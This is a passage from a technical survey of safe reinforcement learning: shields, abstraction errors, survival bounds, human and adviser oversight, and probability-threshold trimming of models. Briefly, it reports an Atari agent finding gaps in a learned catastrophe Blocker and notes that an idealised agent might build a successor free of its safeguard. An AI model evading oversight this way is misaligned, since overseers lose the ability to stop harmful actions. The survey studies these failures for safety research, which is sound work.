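| Submarine game *Seaquest* | running out of oxygen, surfacing too early without any rescued divers | not stated | no violations, and no change in learning speed |
| Pac-Man in an 18×5 grid | colliding with the ghost | under 7 seconds | maze cleared from the first episode |

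In the 9×9 grid, an agent given large penalties for unsafe actions instead of a shield learnt no faster than an ordinary unshielded agent and never reached the same reward.

The experiments show that a shield need not slow learning, and may speed it up by keeping the agent away from situations where it learns little about its task. Könighofer and colleagues caution that a shield can also slow learning, since unsafe states may contain useful information. The tests provide little evidence about imperfect abstractions. In both robot grids, for example, the abstraction described the environment exactly.

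More recently, Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages while a second drone shared its airspace. They computed the shield as if the second drone were trying to cause a collision, so the safety guarantee held whatever the second drone did. The shielded agent never collided and needed a fraction of the training time. In another test, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course at each step. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly all the way round a building, and the drone received a lower reward than it did with shields that accepted a little risk.

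### When the abstraction leaves out an outcome

Including an impossible outcome in the abstraction only makes the shield stricter, although it may then block every useful action. But if the abstraction leaves out a possible outcome, the guarantee can be worthless. For example, if the abstraction omitted an occasional inflow of 3 litres per second, an agent that opened the valve with 93 litres in the tank could have 102 litres three seconds later, even though the shield had permitted every step.

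The delivery robot could have the same problem if its designers had never seen a skid and left it out of the abstraction. Depot and Ledge would still form the winning region, but the action "ledge" would count as safe, and the shield would allow it until the robot broke.

Wrong probabilities don't cause this harm, because the shield doesn't use them. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) states that a shielded agent may violate its requirement if the model's graph of possible transitions differs from the true one. In the abstract of a 2026 talk at ECOOP, a programming conference, Könighofer calls an accurate model of the environment the central assumption of shielding. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for some model the main drawback of their method, but think it is unavoidable because without one there is no way to know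 which actions to forbid.

Software can write the model for a simulated environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model from a grid-world simulator and then computes the shield, so the user never has to write or read the model. But a physical tank or robot has no source code from which to generate a complete list of outcomes.

A shield with a correct list of outcomes can also fail if it is mistaken about the current state. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a vehicle out of states marked "collision", but can't ensure that the vision system recognises an obstacle. Delayed observations are easier to deal with. Cano Córdoba describes shields that handle them by permitting an action only if it is safe in every state the system could have reached by now. For instance, suppose a valve has been open for three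 seconds. With up-to-date readings, the agent may keep it open for one more second at any level up to 97 litres. If the reading is a second old, the level may have risen by 2 litres since then, so the limit falls to 95.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when an assumption behind a shield fails after training. One of their tasks is to control a pump in a mine. The pump must run after high water and must stay off after methane, which it could ignite. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules. The other task is *Seaquest*, where the designers assume that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. After training, the submarine starts to use two per step once its oxygen falls to a certain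 level.

In both tasks, agents with a fixed shield met the requirement in every training episode but in none of the test episodes. Georgescu and colleagues compared them with agents that had an adaptive shield. A monitor checks whether the environment still fits the shield's assumptions. When it doesn't, a program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened, weakens the requirement too if it has become impossible to meet, and computes a new shield. The agents with the adaptive shield succeeded in every test episode in both tasks.

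For the mine, success means meeting the weakened requirement, which lets the pump stay off while there is methane. No shield could have met the original requirement. In *Seaquest*, the adaptive shield gave up some attempts to reach divers but kept the rule that the submarine must not run out of oxygen.

The repair can only start once the unexpected outcome has occurred. The submarine still has oxygen left when the faster consumption becomes apparent, but the delivery robot's first sign that its abstraction is wrong would be a skid, and by then it would have an even chance of breaking.

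## When error states cannot be avoided

A shield needs at least one safe action in every state where it has to protect the agent, but it may lack one for two reasons. In some processes every action carries a risk, so no policy can rule out an error, however well the designer knows the process. In others a safe policy exists, but the agent can't identify it without risking an error.

### When every action carries a risk

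The delivery robot's safe set would be empty if its detour had a one-in-a-billion chance of a skid. "Detour" would be unsafe just like "hurry", although "hurry" is ten million times as likely to cause a skid. The labels would be correct, but they would not help the robot choose, and a shield that enforced them would block every action.

How long can an agent survive in such a process? Suppose that in every non-error state, every action has a probability of at least p of leading directly to an error state. Let S_n be the probability that the agent has met no error state after n steps. Whatever has happened so far and whatever the agent does next, it survives the next step with probability at most 1 − p. So:

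S_{n+1} ≤ (1 − p) S_n, and since S_0 = 1, S_n ≤ (1 − p)^n

The argument covers policies with memory and random choices, and it doesn't require the steps to be independent. For a p of one in a million, it gives these limits:

| Steps | Highest possible chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% |

An agent that acts once a second takes a million steps in under twelve days. With a risk limit of 0.001, it could run for at most about 1,000 steps, or 17 minutes.

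A finite process with an empty safe set need not be dangerous at every step, but an agent that keeps running in it will still reach an error state with probability 1. By the bound from the elimination procedure, the agent reaches an error state within N steps with probability at least q^N, where N is the number of non-error states and q is the smallest nonzero transition probability. Applying the survival argument to blocks of N steps then shows that the risk of an endless run is 1 under every policy. The robot with the slippery detour would eventually break, after two billion trips on average.

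An agent can have a chance of surviving forever if the risk per step shrinks fast enough. Let p_t < 1 be the risk at step t, given survival until then. The chance of surviving forever is the product (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)…, which is above zero exactly when the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … is finite. If p_t = 1/(t+1)², the product is 1/2. If p_t = 1/(t+1), the risk per step still tends to zero, but so does the chance of surviving n steps, which is 1/(n+1). The sum can be finite only if the process itself keeps getting safer or the agent has a safe alternative that it chooses more and more often.

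Standard learning theory requires only that the average loss per step tend to zero, which is too weak when errors are fatal. An agent with a 1/√T risk of a fatal error at each of T steps meets this requirement, but its chance of surviving all T steps is only about e^(−√T). Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore judge a learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. They require its total risk, compared with that of a human or other adviser, to tend to zero as the number of steps grows.

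### Two processes the agent cannot tell apart

Suppose the robot stands at a fork with two untried paths, a and b. In one process, a destroys the robot and b is harmless. The other process is identical except that the two outcomes are swapped. Kosoy (2019) uses such a pair in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* to show that some outside knowledge is necessary. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

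Let x be the probability that the robot tries a before b, and y the probability that it tries b before a. Until it tries one of them, it observes the same things in both processes, so x and y are the same in both, however much memory or computing power it has. Its risk is at least x in the process where a is fatal and at least y in the other. Both risks can be zero only if the robot never tries either path. If it has no third option, such as waiting, x and y add up to 1, and the risk is at least one half in one of the processes.

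Each process has a policy with zero risk, so the robot lacks only information. Someone who knows the paths could solve the problem by telling the robot which one to take.

Many learning algorithms have performance guarantees despite this argument because, as Kosoy explains, their designers assume either that no mistake is irreversible or that the agent starts afresh after each episode. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. A "trap" here is any state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can earn, so the term is broader than "trap state".

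Waiting avoids the danger but can forgo a lot of reward. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either act or abstain in each of T rounds. Abstaining gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 but can lose any amount. Acting gives 1 in one familiar situation, and its reward can change by at most L per unit of distance from there. Suppose every situation the agent meets is at distance T, so that acting might give 1 every time or 1 − LT every time. The agent could lose LT − 1 if it acts even once, and could miss a total reward of T if it never acts. Either way, its loss grows linearly with T in one of the two cases.

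They also prove that if the situations come from a fixed distribution, a cautious agent can make its average loss tend to zero without any help. It acts only in a region around the familiar situation, and stops acting in parts of that region where the evidence shows that acting is harmful. But this agent starts out knowing that abstaining is harmless and that acting is good in the familiar situation.

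### Starting from safe behaviour

García and Fernández also conclude that an agent can't avoid damage in a dangerous environment without some prior knowledge of the task. Since the agent doesn't know in advance where the error states are, they divide the states into known and unknown ones, which the agent can tell apart by itself.

Their method, PI-SRL, begins with a baseline policy that is safe but not very good. The agent first imitates this policy and stores examples of states and the actions taken in them. A state counts as known if it lies within a chosen distance of a stored example. The agent then adds small random changes to its actions to find better ones. If this takes it into an unknown state, the baseline policy takes over and leads it back to a known one.

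Larger random changes help the agent discover more but make damage more likely. With no changes, it stays safe but learns nothing new. García and Fernández applied the method to parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a simulated business.

The method assumes that none of the known states are error states and that the baseline policy can recover from the unknown states the agent reaches. The second assumption would fail for the delivery robot, because if a random change sent it along the ledge and it skidded, no baseline policy could guarantee its recovery.

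Two methods from 2026 also start from something known to be safe, but they calculate how far the agent may go beyond it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) has a safe policy take over when the agent's learned model becomes too uncertain, and derives the latest point at which this must happen. Early in learning, the method may therefore reject safe actions. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) confines the agent to states certified as safe from the measurements so far, and adds states as more measurements reduce the uncertainty. In its tests, the set of certified states grew faster than with an earlier method and required less computation.

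### A human who blocks catastrophic actions

A person can supply the missing knowledge by watching the agent and stopping it in time. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The overseer thus acted as a post-shield without any model of the process.

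A person cannot watch an agent for a hundred million steps, so the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, on the overseer's decisions. The Blocker took over after about four and a half hours of human oversight.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | no catastrophes |
| *Space Invaders* | shooting the agent's own defensive barriers | no catastrophes |
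| *Road Runner* | losing a life on the first level | deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The improvement in *Road Runner* is fifty-fold, but by the survival bound, a constant risk of 0.0001 per frame gives only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 frames.

In *Road Runner*, the agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level than by going on to the second. An earlier version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer. The Blocker's training data probably contained nothing similar. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training examples, which reduced the death rate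 from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. An agent that gains from a catastrophe is in effect searching for gaps in the Blocker, so a low error rate on ordinary play is poor evidence of safety.

Agents that received penalties but were not blocked also kept causing catastrophes in all three games. In *Pong*, even an agent that had mastered the game attempted about 12 catastrophes per thousand episodes. The rate fell to zero only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its preferred action. They conclude that the agent kept forgetting why it should avoid the bottom of the screen. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place after training.

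The main obstacle is the amount of human work. Saunders and colleagues estimate it with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In *Pong*, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would have taken 110 days. The rarer catastrophes are, the longer it takes to collect examples of them, and this doesn't depend on using the now outdated neural networks of 2017.

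The experiments also included only catastrophes that the overseer could prevent at the last moment. This excluded losing a point in *Pong*, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier. The delivery robot poses the same problem, because it is too late to intervene once the robot skids, and the overseer can only block "ledge" in time by already knowing what can follow.

### An adviser who can take over

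An adviser needs to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act or delegate the step to an adviser, who acts in its place. The agent sees which action the adviser chose.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the process and how the adviser behaves in it. It picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while before picking again. Before each action, it checks that the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, and delegates to the adviser if the check fails. After every step, it updates the probabilities and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. If it drops the one it is following, it takes any action that passes the check, or delegates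 if there is none, until it picks again.

At the fork, the agent would have two hypotheses. Under the first, a is fatal and the adviser always takes b. Under the second, a and b are swapped. Neither path passes the check, so the agent delegates once. If the adviser takes b, that refutes the second hypothesis, and the agent can take b by itself from then on.

The proof assumes that in every state the adviser avoids all actions that reduce what the agent can achieve in the long run, and takes a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability ε. Under these assumptions, the agent's total loss compared with the best policy grows at most as the 3/4 power of its planning horizon, and the number of delegations at most as the 1/4 power. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer raises the limit on the loss a thousandfold and the limit on delegations tenfold. Some risk remains because the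 agent may drop the true hypothesis after misleading evidence, but the probability of that shrinks as the horizon grows.

The first assumption is very demanding. It requires an adviser who can already avoid any catastrophe, which Kosoy (2017) calls unrealistic for humans in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, where an earlier form of the result appears. The assumption is hardest to meet when a danger persists until someone removes it. Every delay then reduces the chance of a good outcome, so the adviser would have to know the best way to remove the danger and act on it immediately.

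Kosoy's proof also covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. Plaut and colleagues extend the idea to infinitely many states, where the agent may never see the same state twice. Their agent learns to predict what the adviser would do, and follows the prediction if the adviser has already chosen that action in a similar enough state. Otherwise it asks the adviser. Its total loss compared with the adviser and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the length of the run, so it gradually becomes self-sufficient.

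This depends on what they call local generalisation: an action the adviser chose in one state must be nearly as good in similar states. They mention spots on an X-ray as a case where this might fail. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, size alone would be a misleading measure of similarity.

The number of questions can also remain large. For a state described by n numbers, the limit on questions for avoiding catastrophe over T steps grows like T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Leaving out constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for n = 1, and more than 500,000 for n = 10.

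Local generalisation is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the adviser's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent whose rate of asking tends to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. They divide the situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section is useless in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, the run has a million steps, and the agent has asked about hardly any of the sections, so it has to guess and is wrong about half the time. With L = 1, a wrong action has a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. After half a million such mistakes, the chance of survival is about e^(−12.5), or four in a million. An adviser who knew the correct action in every section would certainly have survived. The positive results therefore also require the adviser's policy to come from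 a class simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) drop the assumption that the process is an MDP. They argue that an agent in such general environments can't guarantee safety without outside help. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. An adviser takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 1,999, a probability of one in a thousand is therefore enough for the adviser to take over.

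When something new happens, the agent becomes cautious, because its past experience can't rule out that endless losses will follow. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes a simple event, including a simple catastrophe, that no adviser has caused before. An event is simple if a short computer program can recognise it, and each extra bit in the program doubles the L required.

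This generality has drawbacks. The agent is an idealisation that no computer could run exactly. It avoids harmless new events as well as dangerous ones, so it can't reach any simply described achievement that is beyond its advisers. It might also build a successor without the same safeguard, and an adviser who took over later might be unable to stop that successor.

### Shields learned from past catastrophes

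Without a safe starting policy or an adviser, an agent can still learn from past errors. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, accept that each mistake will happen once and try to prevent a repeat. Their shield is a table of state–action pairs that have proved catastrophic. It starts empty, and the agent may not repeat any pair in it.

This doesn't avoid the two-process argument, since an agent at the fork may still take the fatal path the first time. It makes sense only if something survives to use the table, such as the other cars in a fleet.

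The method assumes that there are finitely many distinct states, that the table fits in memory, and that the agent learns which action was the mistake. The last assumption is the hardest to meet in practice. When the delivery robot breaks, its last action was "brake", but the mistake was taking the ledge and risking a skid. If the table recorded only the last action, the robot would be forbidden to brake at Skid, where it has no alternative, but could still take the ledge. The mistake is also harder to find because "ledge" is harmless 999 times out of a thousand. Shperberg and colleagues suggest running a simulator backwards from the accident, or having experts investigate it as they do plane crashes.

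The shield was tested in a grid where the agent had to reach a goal and some squares occasionally turned to lava. The agent lost 1,000 points for stepping into lava and earned 10 for reaching the goal. With the shield, it soon found the best route. Without a shield, the same learning algorithm usually learned not to move at all. So did a method designed to avoid risk, which made fewer mistakes as a result. When ten agents shared one table, they learned about ten times faster than with separate tables and made fewer mistakes as a group.

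The researchers deliberately placed lava so that its presence on one square gave no information about any other square, which meant the agents could not generalise from one mistake to the next. About 94 per cent of episodes contained no lava, but there were some 2 × 10^25 possible lava arrangements, far too many for any table to cover. The rate of mistakes fell as the table grew, but an agent could always encounter an arrangement not yet in it.

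## Dropping transitions below a probability threshold

When every action carries some risk, the worst-case rule labels them all unsafe, whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a billion. A designer can distinguish between these risks by treating transitions with probability below some threshold ε as impossible.

### The operation

After choosing ε, the designer trims the model and labels it:

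1. For each action in each state, delete every transition with a probability below ε.
2. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one again.
3. Find the safe set of the trimmed model by elimination, and label the actions by the worst-case rule.

The total probability deleted for an action is its dropped mass, η(s, a). The new probabilities are:

P_ε(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) / (1 − η(s, a)) if P(s′ | s, a) ≥ ε, and otherwise 0

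Step 2 has no effect on the labels, which depend only on supports. It matters when someone uses the trimmed model to calculate rewards or risks.

For the delivery robot, a threshold of 0.005 deletes a single transition:

| Action | Dangerous transition | Deleted? | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ledge | Skid 0.001 | yes | unsafe | safe |
| hurry | Skid 0.01 | no | unsafe | unsafe |
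| brake | Broken 0.5 | no | unsafe | unsafe |

"Detour" and "return" have only one outcome each and stay safe. The safe set still consists of Depot and Ledge, but the robot may now go from one to the other. If the detour had a one-in-a-billion chance of a skid, the safe set would be empty without the rule. The rule drops that transition too, so "detour" is safe again while "hurry" is not.

Any threshold above 0.001 and up to 0.01 gives the labels in the table. A lower threshold changes nothing, and a higher one makes "hurry" safe as well. Above 0.5, "brake" would lose both its outcomes and the rescaling would divide by zero. This can't happen if the threshold ε is at most 1/b, where b is the largest number of outcomes any action has, because every action's most likely outcome has a probability of at least 1/b.

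The rule compares ε with the probability of a transition, which can differ from the probability of harm. Suppose one shortcut destroys the robot outright with probability 0.004. Another makes it skid with probability 0.006, and half of these skids destroy it, so the risk is 0.003. With ε = 0.005, the rule labels the first shortcut safe and the second unsafe, even though the first is riskier. The labels also depend on how finely the model divides an outcome into separate states.

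### Three cutoffs that are easily confused

Authors who ignore unlikely events don't all apply the cutoff to the same probability. It can apply to a single transition, to the chance of reaching a state at all, or to the chance that a whole plan fails. Here is what a cutoff of 0.005 means in each case for a robot that makes n ledge trips and always takes "return":

| What the cutoff applies to | Probability for the robot | Trips before it exceeds 0.005 |
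|---|---|---|
| One transition | 0.001, the chance of a skid on one trip | no limit |
| Reaching a state at all | 1 − 0.999^n, the chance of ever reaching Skid | 5 |
| Failure of the whole plan | 1 − 0.9995^n, the chance that the robot breaks | 10 |

A cutoff on single transitions lets the robot repeat the trip any number of times, because no trip is riskier than the one before. The other two cutoffs account for repetition.

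#### Epsilon-safe planning

*Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 1994) applies the cutoff to the whole plan. The user chooses ε, and the planner looks for a plan that reaches its goal with probability at least 1 − ε. Goldman and Boddy took the idea from the engineering of risky systems, which usually requires a limit on failure "over some period of use".

A plan of this kind is a tree that branches wherever an action has several outcomes. The probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes. The planner works on the most likely unfinished branch first. It can stop once the branches that reach the goal have a total probability of at least 1 − ε, leaving the other branches unfinished.

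Goldman and Boddy give the example of a skier who can drive to either of two resorts. There is a blizzard with probability 0.1. Each road is open with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise. The road to the first resort is open with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.9091, which is enough for an ε of 0.1. For a smaller ε, the skier could plan to try the second resort if the first road is closed. This raises the chance of skiing by less than 0.01, to 0.919, because a blizzard usually closes both roads. If the roads were independent, the chance would be 0.992. To raise it further, they suggest, the skier might consider a resort in another country.

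The simpler of the two planners assumes that outcomes are independent unless the state description records what connects them. The other builds a model of the connections as it plans. In both, everything the planner leaves out counts towards a single limit, ε. A threshold on single transitions does not limit the total, so ten deleted outcomes with a probability of 0.004 each add up to 0.04.

#### CIRCA and the tornado

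CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture, plans reactions for systems such as an automatic pilot and schedules them to meet strict deadlines. In *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models*, Atkins, Durfee and Shin (1996) added to CIRCA a cutoff on the probability of reaching a state. They illustrate the need for it with an aircraft flying into a tornado. The aircraft could lose any of its parts and end up at any altitude, facing any direction, so even listing the possible effects would be difficult. Reactions to all of them would also leave too little time in the schedule for likelier events, such as turbulence or other traffic.

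The planner estimates the probability of each state from the probabilities of the states that lead to it, and removes states whose probability is below the threshold. If the aircraft reaches a removed state, CIRCA detects this and makes a new plan. In one flight simulation, the landing gear had a small chance of failing at any moment, and including this possibility doubled the number of states. With a threshold above the probability of this failure, the planner had to examine at most half as many states.

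The method saves a lot of work, but it is hard to rely on for safety. The user sets the initial threshold, and CIRCA raises it whenever the planned reactions don't fit into the schedule. So the amount of danger CIRCA ignores depends partly on how busy the processor is.

The estimated probabilities can also be too low. Once the planner has worked out what can follow from a state, it doesn't update that state's probability if the aircraft can return there, for instance in a holding pattern. Atkins and colleagues point out that this never makes a probability too high. Underestimating the chance of reaching a goal is cautious, but underestimating a danger can lead the planner to ignore it when it shouldn't. For the delivery robot, the method would give Skid a probability of 0.001 and add nothing for later trips, so a threshold of 0.005 would remove Skid however often the robot took the ledge.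 Detecting the skid when it happened wouldn't help, because no new plan could make it safe to brake.

Atkins and colleagues also warn that if many removed states lead to the same later state, that state may be likely enough to plan for, even though each route to it is unlikely. They consider it virtually impossible to guarantee that this won't happen.

Later methods control the error better. *Introducing Divergence for Infinite Probabilistic Models* (2023) handles processes with infinitely many states by discarding states that the process is unlikely to reach, or from which it is unlikely to reach the target. It computes an interval that contains the true probability of reaching the target and is no wider than a value the user chooses. *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (2026) prunes unlikely branches from a planning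 tree for a group of agents so that the smaller tree still gives a lower bound on the probability of success.

*List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes a state only if no policy can reach it with a probability above the threshold. It redirects transitions into removed states to one artificial state that the process never leaves. For safety, one could count this artificial state as an error state. The calculated risk might then be too high but never too low. This is useful for calculating risks but not for worst-case labels, because "ledge" would then lead to an error state and be labelled unsafe again.

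### Planners that keep only selected outcomes

Some planners drop all but one outcome of each action, even likely ones, so that a fast planner for problems without randomness can find a plan. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that keeps the most likely outcome of each action, follows the resulting plan until something unexpected happens, and then plans again from there. The program won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, although most of the other entries took probabilities into account.

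This works well when mistakes are easy to undo, as when a robot drops a block and can pick it up again. The problem is dead ends, states from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, note that unavoidable dead ends are common, for example when actions may fail or resources are limited. When the outcome that leads to a dead end isn't the most likely one, FF-Replan deletes it and is, in the words of Yoon and colleagues, "completely unaware" of the danger.

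The deleted outcome need not be rare. Suppose someone stranded on a roof can either call for a ladder, which is certain to work, or climb down, with a 40 per cent chance of a fatal fall. Climbing down is more likely to end safely than not, so a planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action has no reason to wait for the ladder. The same method makes both "ledge" and "hurry" look harmless for the delivery robot.

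A later version of FF-Replan keeps every outcome but treats each one as a separate action, so the planner can choose which outcome occurs. This is the opposite of the worst-case rule, under which an opponent chooses the outcome. At Skid, the planner would choose the outcome in which braking returns the robot to the depot.

Both versions failed most of their trials on the 2004 problems in which actions could lead to dead ends. On one of these problems, where blocks could explode, the later version was still the only planner to solve any trials, so planners that used the probabilities did no better there. On a travel problem, the later version solved every trial, while the original version solved none because it kept only the most likely outcomes, which made the goal impossible to reach.

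An outcome's probability alone doesn't determine the effect of ignoring it, and sometimes the bad outcome is the right one to keep. In *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) discuss a car that may get a flat tyre whenever it moves. Only one route to the goal has a spare tyre at every stop. A planner that assumes a flat tyre after every move finds this route, which is the best policy however large the map is, whereas a planner that assumes no flat tyres has no reason to prefer it.

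In *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) propose a compromise. They divide each action's outcomes into primary ones, which can occur any number of times, and exceptions, which the plan allows for at most k times in a run. A counter in the state records how many more exceptions are allowed. When the counter reaches zero, the model deletes the exceptions and rescales the other probabilities, as the threshold operation does.

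Suppose a skid on the ledge is an exception. With k = 0, the planner excludes skids, so "ledge" is safe. With k = 1, it includes one skid, after which the robot may break, so "ledge" is unsafe from the start. But planning with k = 1 could still miss an accident that requires two exceptions, such as a skid followed by a rare brake failure.

### How much the trimmed model can be wrong

Suppose that no action has a dropped mass above η. To use threshold labels, a designer needs to know how much the probability of reaching an error state within H steps under a given policy can differ between the true model and the trimmed one.

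Suppose two robots start in the same state and follow the same policy, the first in the original model and the second in the trimmed model. At each step, the first robot makes a dropped transition with probability η(s, a). Otherwise it makes one of the remaining transitions, with the rescaled probabilities. This is equivalent to the original model because (1 − η(s, a)) × P_ε(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) for every remaining transition. Whenever the first robot makes a remaining transition, the second robot makes the same one.

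The two robots therefore stay together until the first dropped transition. At every step, whatever has happened before, the original robot avoids such a transition with a probability of at least 1 − η. By the same argument as for the survival bound, the robots are still together after H steps with a probability of at least (1 − η)^H. If they are, either both have reached an error state or neither has. So:

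|true risk over H steps − trimmed risk over H steps| ≤ 1 − (1 − η)^H ≤ Hη

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of H events occurs is never more than the sum of their chances.

An agent that starts in the trimmed safe set and takes only actions labelled safe has zero risk in the trimmed model. Threshold labels therefore guarantee that its true risk over H steps is at most 1 − (1 − η)^H.

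Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a more general form of the bound for Markov chains, which are processes without choices of action. It covers any two states whose behaviour differs by at most ε at each step, in a precise sense they define. They also show that no smaller bound holds in general. In their example, one state leads to the target with probability ε at every step and the other never leads there. After k steps, the two states' probabilities of having reached the target differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

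The actual error can be much smaller than the bound. Bian and Abate test their method on a weather model in which the chance of rain depends on humidity, a continuous quantity that they divide into 1,000 bands. The simplified model gives a probability of 0.3654 for two rainy days in a row within the next three days, with an error guaranteed to be at most 0.003. The true value is 0.3658, so the actual error is about a seventh of the bound.

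For the delivery robot with ε = 0.005, only "ledge" has any dropped mass, which is 0.001. The bound therefore needs to count only the steps at which the robot takes "ledge", one for each trip. The trimmed model gives a risk of zero for any number of careful trips. The true risk and the two bounds are:

| Ledge trips (n) | True risk, 1 − 0.9995^n | Bound, 1 − 0.999^n | Simpler bound, 0.001n |
|---|---|---|---|
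| 1 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 63% | 100% |
| 1,386 | 50% | 75% | over 100% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 99% | over 100% |

The bound is too high because it counts every skid as breaking the robot, but only half of them do. If braking always broke the robot, the bound would be exact. From the 1,386th trip onwards, the robot is more likely than not to have broken, although every action it took was labelled safe.

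### How small the threshold must be

The bound shows which thresholds are compatible with a risk limit ν. If no action loses more than m outcomes, each with a probability below ε, the dropped mass is at most mε and the risk over H steps is at most Hmε. To keep this within the limit, it is enough that:

ε ≤ ν / (H × m)

Kearns and Singh (2002) use the same reasoning for a different purpose in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They show that in a model with N states, an agent has at most a βNT chance of making any transition of probability β or less within T steps. An agent that learns a model from experience can therefore misjudge very small probabilities without much effect on its expected reward. The effect can be as large as βNT times the largest total reward at stake, so β has to be smaller when more reward is at stake.

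For a risk limit of 0.001, these are the largest thresholds that the formula allows:

| Steps (H) | One dropped outcome per action | Ten dropped outcomes per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 billion |

An agent that acts once a second for a year takes about 32 million steps. If each action has one dropped outcome, the agent would need a threshold of about 1 in 32 billion.

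A threshold that seems strict for one step can therefore be much too high for a long run. The robot's threshold of 0.005 is too high for this limit even for a single step, since it would also have deleted a skid with probability 0.0049. With the actual dropped mass of 0.001, the bound allows one ledge trip. The true risk of two trips is still within the limit, because 1 − 0.9995² is just under 0.001.

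The designer can limit the dropped probability directly by deleting each action's outcomes from the least likely upwards and stopping before their total probability exceeds ν/H. The risk over H steps is then at most ν, however many outcomes are dropped.

### Why there is no bound without a horizon

As H grows, 1 − (1 − η)^H tends to 1 for any positive η, so the bound eventually rules out nothing. A better proof could not fix this, because the error in the computed risk can actually be that large. Suppose an agent stays in one state and has a positive probability p of falling into an error state at each step. By the survival bound, its risk over an endless run is 1, however small p is. If the designer deletes the transition to the error state, the computed risk becomes 0.

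The same happens to a robot that takes the ledge forever. In any one finite model, a small enough threshold avoids the problem, but only because it is below the probability of every transition that leads to danger. No positive threshold is small enough for all models.

*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, valid for every ε above zero, of three states that differ by at most ε in their one-step behaviour. The process reaches the target with probability 0 from the first state, 1/2 from the second and 1 from the third.

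*Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) helps to explain the jump. It proves, for a class of games that includes MDPs, that a small enough change in the transition probabilities changes the best achievable result only slightly, provided that the supports stay the same. If the supports change, the result does not hold in general. If the robot's chance of a skid falls from 0.001 to one in a billion, the risk of taking the ledge forever is still 1. The risk falls to 0 only when the chance of a skid is zero, and deleting the transition makes it zero by removing Skid from the support.

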